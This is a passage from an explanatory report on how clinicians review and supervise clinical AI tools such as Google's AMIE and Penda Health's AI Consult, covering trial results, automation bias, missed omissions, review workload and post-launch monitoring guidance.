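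Another likely reason is that the reviewers worked from the same transcript as the AI and could not examine the patient or ask questions. A reviewer with only the transcript can catch a note that contradicts the conversation, but has no special advantage in choosing between two diagnoses that both fit the conversation. A better design would direct the reviewer's attention to facts, urgency and follow-up, and make it easy to call the patient.

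The reviewers asked for something similar, and most of what they wanted would be easy to add. In interviews with seven of them, reviewers said that editing was mentally demanding and that the choice between sending the message and requesting a follow-up was too restrictive. They wanted to be able to call the patient themselves, order tests or send an ambulance. They also wanted bullet points in place of AMIE's long paragraphs, and a label showing whether the case came from an emergency department or an ordinary clinic.

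The researchers acknowledge that the trial has large limits. It used actors instead of patients and scenarios with known answers, and the clinicians worked in an unfamiliar format with no physical examination. Physicians learn to test diagnoses while they take a history, so a ban on discussing diagnoses may have disrupted their reasoning. In *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, Google's own summary of the work, Stutz and Harris (2025) write that the format would probably "significantly underestimate clinicians' capabilities." The trial therefore cannot show that AMIE is better than a primary care physician. This problem affects the finding about edits less because that finding compares AMIE's drafts before and after review, though it still depends on how well the raters could judge them.

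### Live supervision in a Boston clinic

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested a different version of AMIE with real patients at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version did tell patients about possible diagnoses, presenting them as topics to discuss with their clinician, so the study needed someone who could step in immediately.

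One of seven internal medicine physicians watched each chat over a video call in which the patient shared their screen. The physician's own camera was off. The study gave them four reasons to stop a chat:

- immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
- significant emotional distress caused by the interaction with the AI
- potential for clinical harm, in the physician's judgment
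- a request from the patient to stop

When the chat ended, the supervising physician spoke to the patient and corrected any errors. After the first ten patients, recruitment paused as planned while staff read all the transcripts and checked that the supervision was working.

The supervisors never stopped a chat, but they added something on three occasions. They asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. A count of stops alone would have missed all three, so a hospital running a similar pilot should also record what supervisors add.

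Zero stops in 100 chats is encouraging, but it is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 3%. The study excluded pregnant patients, mental health complaints and anyone whom triage staff had sent to emergency care. None of the participants needed emergency care, so the study could not test whether AMIE would recognize a patient who did. Patients knew that a doctor was watching, which may have changed how they behaved. Halfway through, the team replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses were slow, so each model was used in only about half of the conversations.

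The clinician who later saw the patient was supposed to receive the transcript and a summary before the visit. In 16 of the 60 surveys returned (27%), clinicians reported having no chance to read either. AMIE was not connected to the patient record, so research staff had to store each transcript securely and email it. When a resident saw the patient, the transcript went to the resident and not to the attending physician supervising the visit. If the hospital had been relying on this second review for safety, about a quarter of the surveyed visits would have gone without it.

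Clinicians who did read the material rated it helpful in 75% of the remaining 44 surveys. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its top diagnosis was correct in 56%. Physicians who did not know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and plans about as highly as the clinicians', but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had the advantage of examining the patient, seeing the patient's record and, usually, reading AMIE's transcript.

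Live supervision takes a physician's attention for the whole conversation, so it cannot save physician time, but it makes sense for a launch. A hospital could start with it, pause to read the transcripts, and then move to asynchronous review if the supervisors had found little to correct. Vedadi and colleagues describe an intermediate arrangement for Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan. A general practitioner has to rate every reply within 15 minutes and can take over the conversation. A patient could still act on a bad reply before the practitioner rates it.

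### AI Consult, where the AI does the checking

At Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, clinicians see the patient and make the decisions while software called AI Consult checks for mistakes. Most of these clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship and often work without a senior colleague to ask. Michigan Public (2026) describes one clinical officer, Njeri, who heard a whoosh through her stethoscope that suggested a heart defect in an infant. She credits the tool with helping her catch something she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

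The first version of AI Consult, in 2024, gave feedback when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. The second version runs automatically whenever the clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, and sends what the clinician has entered so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. A green check mark means the model found no concerns. A yellow bell offers advice that the clinician may open or ignore. A red alert covers the screen, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing but does not have to follow it.

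*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes how Penda arrived at this design. Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan to the patient and was embarrassed to take it back. Red alerts for incomplete histories were reasonable but so frequent that Penda relaxed the threshold, though missing vital signs still triggered a red alert. Penda added the green check mark late in the process because clinicians had been waiting in case an alert was coming. Once the clinics were using the tool, responses became too slow to be useful, and engineers had to bring the average below three seconds.

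In early 2025, Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult. The study covered almost 40,000 visits, and 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 of them without knowing which clinicians had it. After a one-month introduction, clinicians with AI Consult made 32% fewer errors in history-taking, 10% fewer in choosing tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. Penda would have to use the tool in about 18 visits to prevent one diagnostic error.

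During the introductory month, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. Clinicians were seeing red alerts and continuing without resolving them. Penda tracked this with a "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check of any category was still red. The rate began at 35–40% both among clinicians with the tool and among those without it, for whom the software ran silently in the background. Penda then appointed colleagues as coaches and showed clinicians how their rates compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

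The coaching clearly mattered, but ranking clinicians by how many red alerts they resolve also rewards them for following wrong ones. A hospital that copies this measure should have someone review a sample of alerts and credit clinicians who correctly rejected them.

The error reductions also call for caution because the raters saw records rather than patients. A tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could improve the ratings more than the care. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly better than chance on whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees co-wrote it. After eight days, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not significant.

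A later trial examined patient outcomes more rigorously. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomized 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and followed about 9,700 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, or having a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. Adjusting for clinic and clinician shifted the estimate in the tool's favor, but the difference could still easily be due to chance.

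The trial was only large enough to detect a halving of treatment failure, so it does not rule out a smaller benefit. An expert panel again rated the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes higher in the AI group. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, and the model cost about four cents per patient.

The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It considered 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinicians' response was justified in 28% of cases. This trial added no incentives to use the tool, and weak uptake may partly explain why better advice did not improve outcomes. Another reason is surely that most primary care patients recover anyway.

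### Who should judge first

In AI-first review, as in guardrailed AMIE, the clinician starts from the AI's proposal. In clinician-first review, as at Penda, the clinician commits to a decision before seeing the AI's feedback. The Google and Penda studies did not compare the two orders and differ in too many other ways to show which is better, but they do show the drawbacks of each.

In clinician-first review, the clinician records a judgment before the AI can influence it, which makes disagreement between them informative. In the 2025 Penda study, physician raters found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits where the final diagnosis check was red, 35% where it was yellow and 21% where it was green. A hospital could therefore send unresolved red cases to a senior clinician. It should not treat green as an all-clear, since the raters still found errors in about one in five of those visits.

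The drawback is that a clinician has to do the whole visit first, so AI Consult may improve care but does not let a clinic see more patients. AI-first review can, but it shows reviewers an answer before they have formed their own. The supervisors in the Boston study warned that clinicians might anchor on AMIE's diagnoses for this reason.

A mixed order, which Google did not test, might keep much of the benefit of both. The AI would take the history. The physician would read the transcript and the factual half of the note, then write down the most likely diagnosis and the most dangerous one to miss before opening the AI's assessment and plan. Guardrailed AMIE already writes the factual half of its note first, so the cockpit would only have to hide the second half for a minute or two.

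Physicians who commit to an answer first may then defend it even when the AI's answer is better. If the AI is usually right and the physician has no extra information, making the physician's view more independent could lead to even more harmful edits than the Google trial found. This is a serious objection to using the mixed order for every case, but it is weaker when the physician has examined the patient, or when missing a diagnosis could be fatal and a disagreement would lead to a phone call or a third opinion. The AI can go first on a visit note because the doctor can check the note against memory.

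### How many reviews fit into a shift

Review can be slow even when the AI's drafts are good. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports on how well patients with chronic diseases were following their treatment. The screen showed each section of text beside the charts that supported it. The physicians changed only about 8% of the content, but they checked every line because they felt responsible for it. They rated the effort as about the same as writing the reports by hand, which typically took at least 15 minutes each.

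Three physicians are too few to generalize from, and most of the cases were urgent. But the result is consistent with the Google trial, because the AI did different work in each. Guardrailed AMIE interviewed the patient, slow work that the physician did not have to repeat. The reporting tool mainly organized data that the physician had to read anyway. A hospital should expect large time savings only where the AI takes over work that the reviewer does not have to redo.

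The number of cases that fit into a shift is:

cases = working minutes ÷ (review minutes per case + share needing follow-up × minutes per follow-up)

Suppose a physician spends a seven-hour shift (420 minutes) only reviewing cases from a system like guardrailed AMIE. If a full text consultation takes 20 minutes and a review takes 60% as long, each review takes 12 minutes. In the Google trial, reviewers declined to send AMIE's message in 6.7% of cases. If each of those patients also gets a full consultation, the average case takes about 13.3 minutes. The physician can then handle 31 cases in the shift, compared with 21 consultations without AI.

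That is a gain of about 50%, which depends on the share of cases that need follow-up but not on the 20-minute assumption. If that share reached 40%, review plus follow-up would take physicians as long as seeing every patient directly.

The next table shows how long the physician can spend on each review as the hospital schedules more cases.

| Cases in the shift | Minutes left for each review | Enough for a 12-minute review? |
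| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 19.7 | Yes |
| 30 | 12.7 | Barely |
| 40 | 9.2 | No |
| 60 | 5.7 | No |
| 100 | 2.9 | No |

A physician with 60 cases will still finish the shift with 60 recorded approvals, but each case will have had less than half the time a careful review takes.

Doctors who fit reviews around their own patients reach the limit sooner. A doctor with 30 minutes a day for AI-drafted replies can review 20 if each needs 90 seconds with the record open. If 50 arrive, the doctor has 36 seconds for each. If three of them also require a five-minute phone call, the other 47 get 19 seconds each, which is hardly enough to read the patient's message.

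A hospital should replace these assumed minutes with its own by timing several clinicians as they carefully review real drafts. It is safer to base the schedule on the slower reviewers than on the average, and the schedule needs some spare time for days with harder cases. If the drafts still don't fit in the time available, the hospital can add reviewers or have the AI draft less. It can also decide openly that some tasks no longer need approval, if it has the evidence for an A3 permission.

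The software should enforce the limit too. If a clinician's cap is 31 cases a day, the 32nd goes to another clinician or waits until the next day, and the hospital can see that it is short of reviewers.

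## How clinician review fails

A reviewing clinician corrects some of an AI's errors and introduces others, so review can leave patients better or worse off. Three numbers decide which. Call the share of AI outputs that are harmful e. The reviewer corrects a share c of those (the catch rate) and spoils a share h of the sound ones. The error rate after review is then:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)h

The first part counts harmful outputs that the reviewer missed, and the second counts sound outputs that the reviewer made harmful.

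Suppose 5% of an AI's outputs are harmful, and the reviewer corrects 60% of them and spoils 1% of the rest. Out of 1,000 outputs, the reviewer misses 20 of the 50 harmful ones and spoils about 10 of the 950 sound ones. Review therefore cuts the error rate from 5% to 2.95%. If the hospital then buys a better AI with an error rate of 1%, the same reviewer misses only 4 harmful outputs but still spoils about 10 sound ones. The error rate with review is then 1.39%, higher than the 1% without it.

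| Harmful before review | Reviewer misses | Reviewer adds | Harmful after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 8.00% | 0.80% | 8.80% |
| 5% | 2.00% | 0.95% | 2.95% |
| 2% | 0.80% | 0.98% | 1.78% |
| 1% | 0.40% | 0.99% | 1.39% |

Review breaks even when e equals h/(c + h), which is about 1.6% here. This reviewer helps if the system is weaker than that and does harm if it is stronger. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, gives an example with a weaker system, speech-recognition software, where human review cut clinically significant errors in notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A commentary from Medical Protection, which defends doctors in legal disputes, warns that the clinician may become "the weak link" as AI improves, although its author thinks current systems are still too fragile for that.

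The table probably overstates the benefit of reviewing strong systems, because it assumes that the catch rate stays the same. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that people monitor automated systems poorly, especially very reliable ones, because attention fades when there is rarely anything to find. If the reviewer's catch rate halved to 30% as the AI improved to a 1% error rate, the final error rate would be 1.69%.

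The formula leaves out how severe each error is. A reviewer who catches one missed heart attack and makes ten replies slightly misleading has probably done more good than harm, yet the formula counts ten errors against one. A hospital can partly fix this by running the calculation separately for severe errors. The formula also leaves out accountability and trust. A patient may want a named person who can explain the decision, and some patients would refuse a treatment that no doctor had looked at. These can be good reasons to keep a review that adds errors, but the hospital should not then count that review as a safety check.

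### Reviewers who make good answers worse

Clinician review can introduce errors as well as remove them, though people who discuss AI safety in hospitals tend to treat it only as a filter. In the guardrailed AMIE trial, physicians' edits worsened the AI's diagnosis more often than they improved it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) provides figures from which one can work out roughly how this happens.

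In one study, 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and a CT or MRI scan. Some had no AI, and others saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4 in one of three formats. The most successful format gave one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, and the AI was right in 80% of cases. When it was right, radiologists gave a different answer 6–9% of the time. When it was wrong, they rejected its answer about 70% of the time.

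But the AI alone was still more accurate than any group of radiologists, so the radiologists must have replaced more right answers with wrong ones than they corrected. The AI gave four right answers for every wrong one, and the radiologists replaced at most 9.2% of the right ones with wrong ones, so they can have corrected no more than about 37% of the wrong ones. In the other cases, they rejected a wrong answer and gave another wrong answer. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and a current model would probably make fewer errors, so reviewers would have fewer errors to correct and more right answers they could mistakenly change.

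Physicians can also leave out good advice from an AI. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), 101 US generalist physicians wrote management plans for real cases that doctors had sent to specialists. Each physician handled some cases without AI, some with a chat window to GPT-5.4, and some with any resource they liked. Having AI available improved the plans, but physicians often omitted the AI's valuable recommendations and scored below many AI systems working alone. If they had included those recommendations, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' own plans and the AI's. The study tested physicians consulting an AI, so it doesn't directly measure h for someone approving drafts.

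### Trust in the machine

The best-known cause of missed errors is automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strong it can be. The researchers gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

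Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did much better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The AI was wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms, a much higher error rate than a hospital would tolerate in a product, so the exact figures won't carry over to practice. Rarer errors might be even easier to miss, though, because radiologists would have less reason to become suspicious.

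Radiologists in that experiment saw a suggestion with every image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested whether doctors would be safer if they could decide when to consult the AI. The researchers randomized 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o if they wished. One group received sound advice on all six cases, while the researchers inserted errors into the other group's advice on three of them.

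Physicians given sound AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given faulty advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points overall and 18.3 points for the top diagnosis alone. The faulty advice contained errors in only half the cases. If the advice worked equally well for both groups on the other half, the 14-point average means a loss of about 28 points on the cases with errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* adds that about 70% of participants in each group chose to consult the AI, so making it optional did not keep most physicians from seeing the errors.

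The trial had no group without AI. It shows how much worse physicians do with bad advice than with good advice, but some of that gap comes from missing the help that good advice provides. Physicians might have struggled with the cases that came with bad advice even without AI.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 voice consultations that thirteen Spanish family doctors held with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to all of them but showed its suggestions in only some. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases if they could see it and 38.8% if they could not. The difference could be due to chance, and one of the three authors works for the assistant's manufacturer.

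Over a third of the time, doctors made the AI's mistake on their own, presumably because the case was misleading to both. Reviewers cannot catch an error they would have made themselves, however skeptical they are of AI. Studies that measure how often doctors agree with a wrong AI will therefore overstate automation bias unless they also measure how often doctors make the same error alone.

Trust in AI also leads clinicians to miss errors in more routine work. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained significant errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors as a misspelled drug name, outdated COVID-19 vaccination advice, a failure to recognize urgent signs of a blood clot, and the treatment of a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening emergency, as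 a stomach bug. Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only one physician corrected all four. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the average physician missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, yet 90% of the physicians considered the drafts trustworthy and 75% considered them safe.

If reviewers catch one-third of errors and spoil 1% of sound drafts, review does harm whenever the AI's error rate is below about 2.9%, up from 1.6% at the earlier catch rate.

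Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty message without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft but left the error in. An edit is therefore poor evidence that a doctor checked the content, and a hospital that counts edited messages as properly reviewed will overestimate how many were. The study was a small simulation, and the physicians could not call the patient or rely on knowing them.

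*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* provides some evidence that doctors don't copy AI output wholesale. In this trial with real patients, a chatbot called PreA assisted some consultations. Software did hardly better than chance at telling the notes of doctors who had the chatbot from those of doctors who didn't. But nobody planted errors in PreA's output, so the trial can't show what the doctors would have done with a wrong assessment.

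### Lack of time

Doctors may approve a faulty AI draft because they trust it too much, but a doctor with only 20 seconds to review it may approve it without trusting it. These causes are easy to confuse because the result is the same, but they need different remedies. If the problem is time, doctors should catch a smaller share of errors when the queue is long and a larger share when it is short, and the software's logs should contain approvals made without opening the transcript or the record. If the problem is trust, doctors will miss errors on quiet days too.

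AHRQ notes that people rely on automation more under time pressure or a heavy workload. It also points out that hospitals buy these tools to reduce clinicians' workload, but the reduction may come from clinicians reviewing less carefully. In the Biro study, physicians missed most of the errors, and 80% agreed that the drafts had reduced their cognitive workload.

Careful review takes time even when the AI has written the whole draft. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note, or 90 minutes a day for a doctor who sees 20 patients. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that mistakes in drafts add to the work, based on research that included 146,000 conversations on an online patient portal.

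More time alone would not stop reviewers from missing errors. The physicians in Pakistan had 12.5 minutes per case, with no other patients waiting, and Spitzer's radiologists had no time limit, yet errors got through in both trials. Neither trial varied the time allowed, so they don't show how much time matters.

### Errors of omission

A doctor reviewing an AI-written note can see a drug allergy that the AI invented, but a note that omits a real allergy looks as complete as a correct one. To catch the omission, the doctor has to remember the allergy or find it elsewhere.

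Omissions are also very common. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits of AI-written clinical notes in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. Wu and colleagues found that omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors in medical recommendations across the AI systems they tested. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians who gave feedback on AI summaries of patient records reported missing information more often than invented information.

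Clinicians seem to worry more about errors that are easier to see. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor for LLM-based clinical AI* (Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues, 2026) describes the lead author's interviews with eight clinicians. All eight raised hallucinations, meaning invented content, as a concern, but none had thought seriously about omissions until asked.

Roberts and colleagues explain why the usual safeguard, source links, does not catch facts that an AI summary leaves out. Many products link each statement in the summary to its source in the patient's record, so a doctor can check whether the statement is true. An omitted fact has no link to check. The software's search of the record may have missed it, or the language model may not have used it after the search found it, and the doctor cannot tell which. The only complete check is to read the whole record,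 which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

Reviewers can also miss small changes in wording that alter a note's meaning. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* argues that clinicians have to detect changes in intent or emphasis that are not always apparent from the text. A note can report every symptom correctly but give the main complaint too little emphasis.

Humans are not always worse at finding omissions. Fox and colleagues point out that physicians in a planted-error study by Biro and colleagues caught omissions about as often as factual errors. But in the reply that missed the child's ketoacidosis, the symptoms were in the patient's own message, so a physician who read it carefully could have noticed what the reply left out. It is harder to notice the omission of a blood test that appears nowhere on the reviewer's screen.

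A second AI may not reliably catch what the first one left out of a consultation note. Fox and colleagues tested eight designs of AI checker on pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. Given the transcript of the consultation, the checkers scored the flawed note lower 79–94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50–63% of the time when it was an omission. Chance would give 50%.

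The checker did better when it first listed the facts that the transcript established, then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method found 24.6% of the notes with omissions, with false alarms on 2.7% of complete notes. Another found 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%. These catch rates are still low, but the idea is useful for human reviewers too. Before opening the draft, a doctor could write down the four or five facts that must be in it and then look for each one, because asking "Is anything missing?" doesn't identify what to look for.

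### Fear of blame

A reviewer can also recognize an error and approve it anyway. The mock-jury results suggest that a doctor is legally safer ordering an unnecessary biopsy than overriding an alert that may prove right.

Fear of a lawsuit differs from automation bias because the doctor's private judgment is correct. Training doctors to be more skeptical would not help a doctor who is already skeptical but worried about being sued.

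There is very little direct evidence of how often doctors follow an AI against their own judgment for fear of being sued. Most of the trials above could not measure this because they used simulations or written cases, in which no patient could sue. Doctors who defer for this reason would probably override the AI freely when it recommends doing nothing and hardly ever when it recommends a scan or a biopsy. That pattern in a hospital's records would suggest that fear of lawsuits plays a part, although it could also mean that the AI recommends doing nothing too often. Hospitals could get better evidence by having doctors record their own opinion before they see the AI's. If doctors often write "benign" and then order the biopsy after an AI alert, the hospital should ask them why.

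### Is the oversight only symbolic?

Abulibdeh and colleagues make the broadest case against this kind of review in *Who's really in the loop?*, a June 2026 viewpoint in the Lancet. They argue that human-in-the-loop oversight works more as "symbolic reassurance" than as protection, partly because clinicians work under constraints that keep them from questioning AI outputs properly. The evidence on time and trust largely supports this point about constraints.

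AI can spread existing inequities at a much larger scale than any one clinician, and a single, supposedly neutral reviewer may miss harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. Studies of individual reviewers cannot address these problems. For example, a triage tool might underestimate pain in older women from one ethnic minority. A nurse who sees two such patients a month could check both scores conscientiously and never have enough cases to notice the pattern. Finding it requires comparing results across thousands of patients.

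The viewpoint adds that requiring a human to be continuously available is unrealistic in low- and middle-income countries where clinicians have very large patient loads, and may increase risk. The Penda clinics in Kenya avoided part of this problem by having the AI check the clinician.

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose treating AI as one voice in a clinical discussion and giving communities control of its governance, including the power to suspend harmful systems. They also propose moving liability from clinicians to the organizations that design and deploy the tools, which would directly address fear of blame. A community body with data on many patients could also act on the triage tool's bias, which the nurse could not do.

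Supporters of clinician review argue that these failures come from poorly designed review, and that hospitals can design it better. Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen agree that putting a clinician in the loop is not enough, and say the clinician also needs knowledge, time, authority and the practical ability to intervene. Duke Health describes a framework for building in these conditions at every stage, from buying a system to retiring it. On this view, oversight should not depend on individual vigilance.

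This reply is convincing about time and authority, because a hospital can cap caseloads and protect doctors who override an alert. It is much less convincing about omissions, because nobody has a good way to check for them that also saves time. It also doesn't help when the AI is better than the reviewer at the task, since even a rested, well-informed and legally protected doctor will change some right answers to wrong ones. "Symbolic" is too strong a word for all review, given how much review improved the speech-recognition notes, but it may be accurate for a hospital that has installed an approval button and measured nothing.

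### What researchers have tried

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians first answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its cited sources, and then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

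Committing to an answer first did not fully protect clinicians from the AI's mistakes. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in only about 65% of cases. The study had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so its results do not show whether answering first helped. Everett and colleagues tested both orders in a randomized trial. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but doctors and AI together did not automatically do better than AI alone.

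**Showing uncertainty.** *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial of 72 physicians with AI training, reports the most encouraging result. The trial resembled Qazi's, with six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained deliberate errors in three of them. Half of the physicians also saw the AI's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, yellow or green light. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

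The trial tested both signals together, so the results don't show how much each contributed. The traffic light is partly a second check by three independent AI models, and it probably works best on errors like those in the trial, which were inserted on purpose and may be easy for the models to detect. When ChatGPT makes an error on its own, the other three may make the same one, and the doctor then sees a green light beside a wrong answer. A hospital should test such a signal on the AI's own past errors before relying on it.

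**Explaining the answer.** Regulators put a lot of weight on AI explanations, but studies of them have had mixed results. *AI Consilium* cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. It also cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* similarly reports that extra step-by-step reasoning could not undo the harm from biased output.

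Spitzer and colleagues are more optimistic, concluding that step-by-step reasoning from the AI helps physicians identify its errors. This reasoning raised radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 points compared with having no AI, but the data on how often radiologists followed the AI only partly support the conclusion. The ranges in the table depend on whether the explanation itself was correct.

| What the radiologist saw | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
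| --- | --- | --- |
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, briefly justified | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

Step-by-step reasoning was far better than a ranked list at stopping radiologists from following wrong advice, but no better than giving hardly any explanation. Some of its advantage came from the AI being right more often, in 80% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 75% without it. When the researchers looked only at cases where the AI was right in every format or wrong in every format, the benefit of the reasoning was no longer significant. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a ranked list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering anything that isn't on it. Many doctors would still expect the list to be the safest format because it resembles how they are taught to think.

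Citations can likewise help physicians resist a wrong AI answer or lead them to accept it. In Chanda's study, physicians who had been right kept their answer against a wrong AI in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of its sources supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and physicians who already found the AI persuasive may have judged its sources more generously. Still, a real citation next to a wrong answer seems particularly dangerous, and a reviewer should check that the source applies to this patient as well as that it exists.

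All 44 physicians in Qazi's trial had 20 hours of training, including practice in critically evaluating AI output, and faulty advice still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped. At Penda, coaching and comparisons with colleagues changed how clinicians responded to alerts, which suggests that feedback on a clinician's own cases may work better than a course taken beforehand. To give that feedback, a hospital has to know which errors its reviewers missed.

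## Measuring whether supervision works

Hospitals usually test clinical AI before launch, but there is much less published evidence of how they check its supervision afterward. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continued clinician oversight after launch. This finding is worrying, but it does not establish the headline's claim that oversight ends at launch, because a hospital may supervise a system without describing this in a paper. The review is also hard to check because Yesil does not name it.

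Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) describes a survey in which about a quarter of hospitals were using FDA-cleared imaging AI in 2022, with little comprehensive piloting or monitoring. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, concludes that governance after deployment exists but is not fully specified, and that there is little mature evidence from routine care. Some studies that monitor AI don't measure its accuracy. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) cites a trial of AI note-taking that covered 8,527 visits and measured documentation time and burnout, but not whether the notes were accurate or complete.

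### What accreditors and health services ask for

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies, issued guidance on using AI responsibly. Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations* lists ongoing quality monitoring and voluntary safety reporting among the guidance's seven elements. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI*, monitoring should be proportionate to risk, and each health system should name the people responsible and repeat its validation regularly. A health system can do the monitoring itself or hire another company, including the supplier of its patient record system. The Joint Commission and CHAI call the guidance an initial, high-level document,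 so hospitals still have to choose their own measures and thresholds.

The Joint Commission followed it in 2026 with a voluntary certification for hospitals and health systems that have the governance, safeguards, monitoring processes and education to use AI responsibly (24x7, *Joint Commission releases voluntary responsible use AI healthcare certification*). It designed the certification to work for small rural clinics as well as major health systems (Olsen, 2026, *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?*). Hackensack Meridian Health became the first to earn it in August (Hughes, 2026, *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification*). Radiology will have its own program, starting with 10 pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*).

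Certification gives a hospital a reason to set up monitoring, but the hospital could have every process on that list and still not know what share of the AI's errors its reviewers catch.

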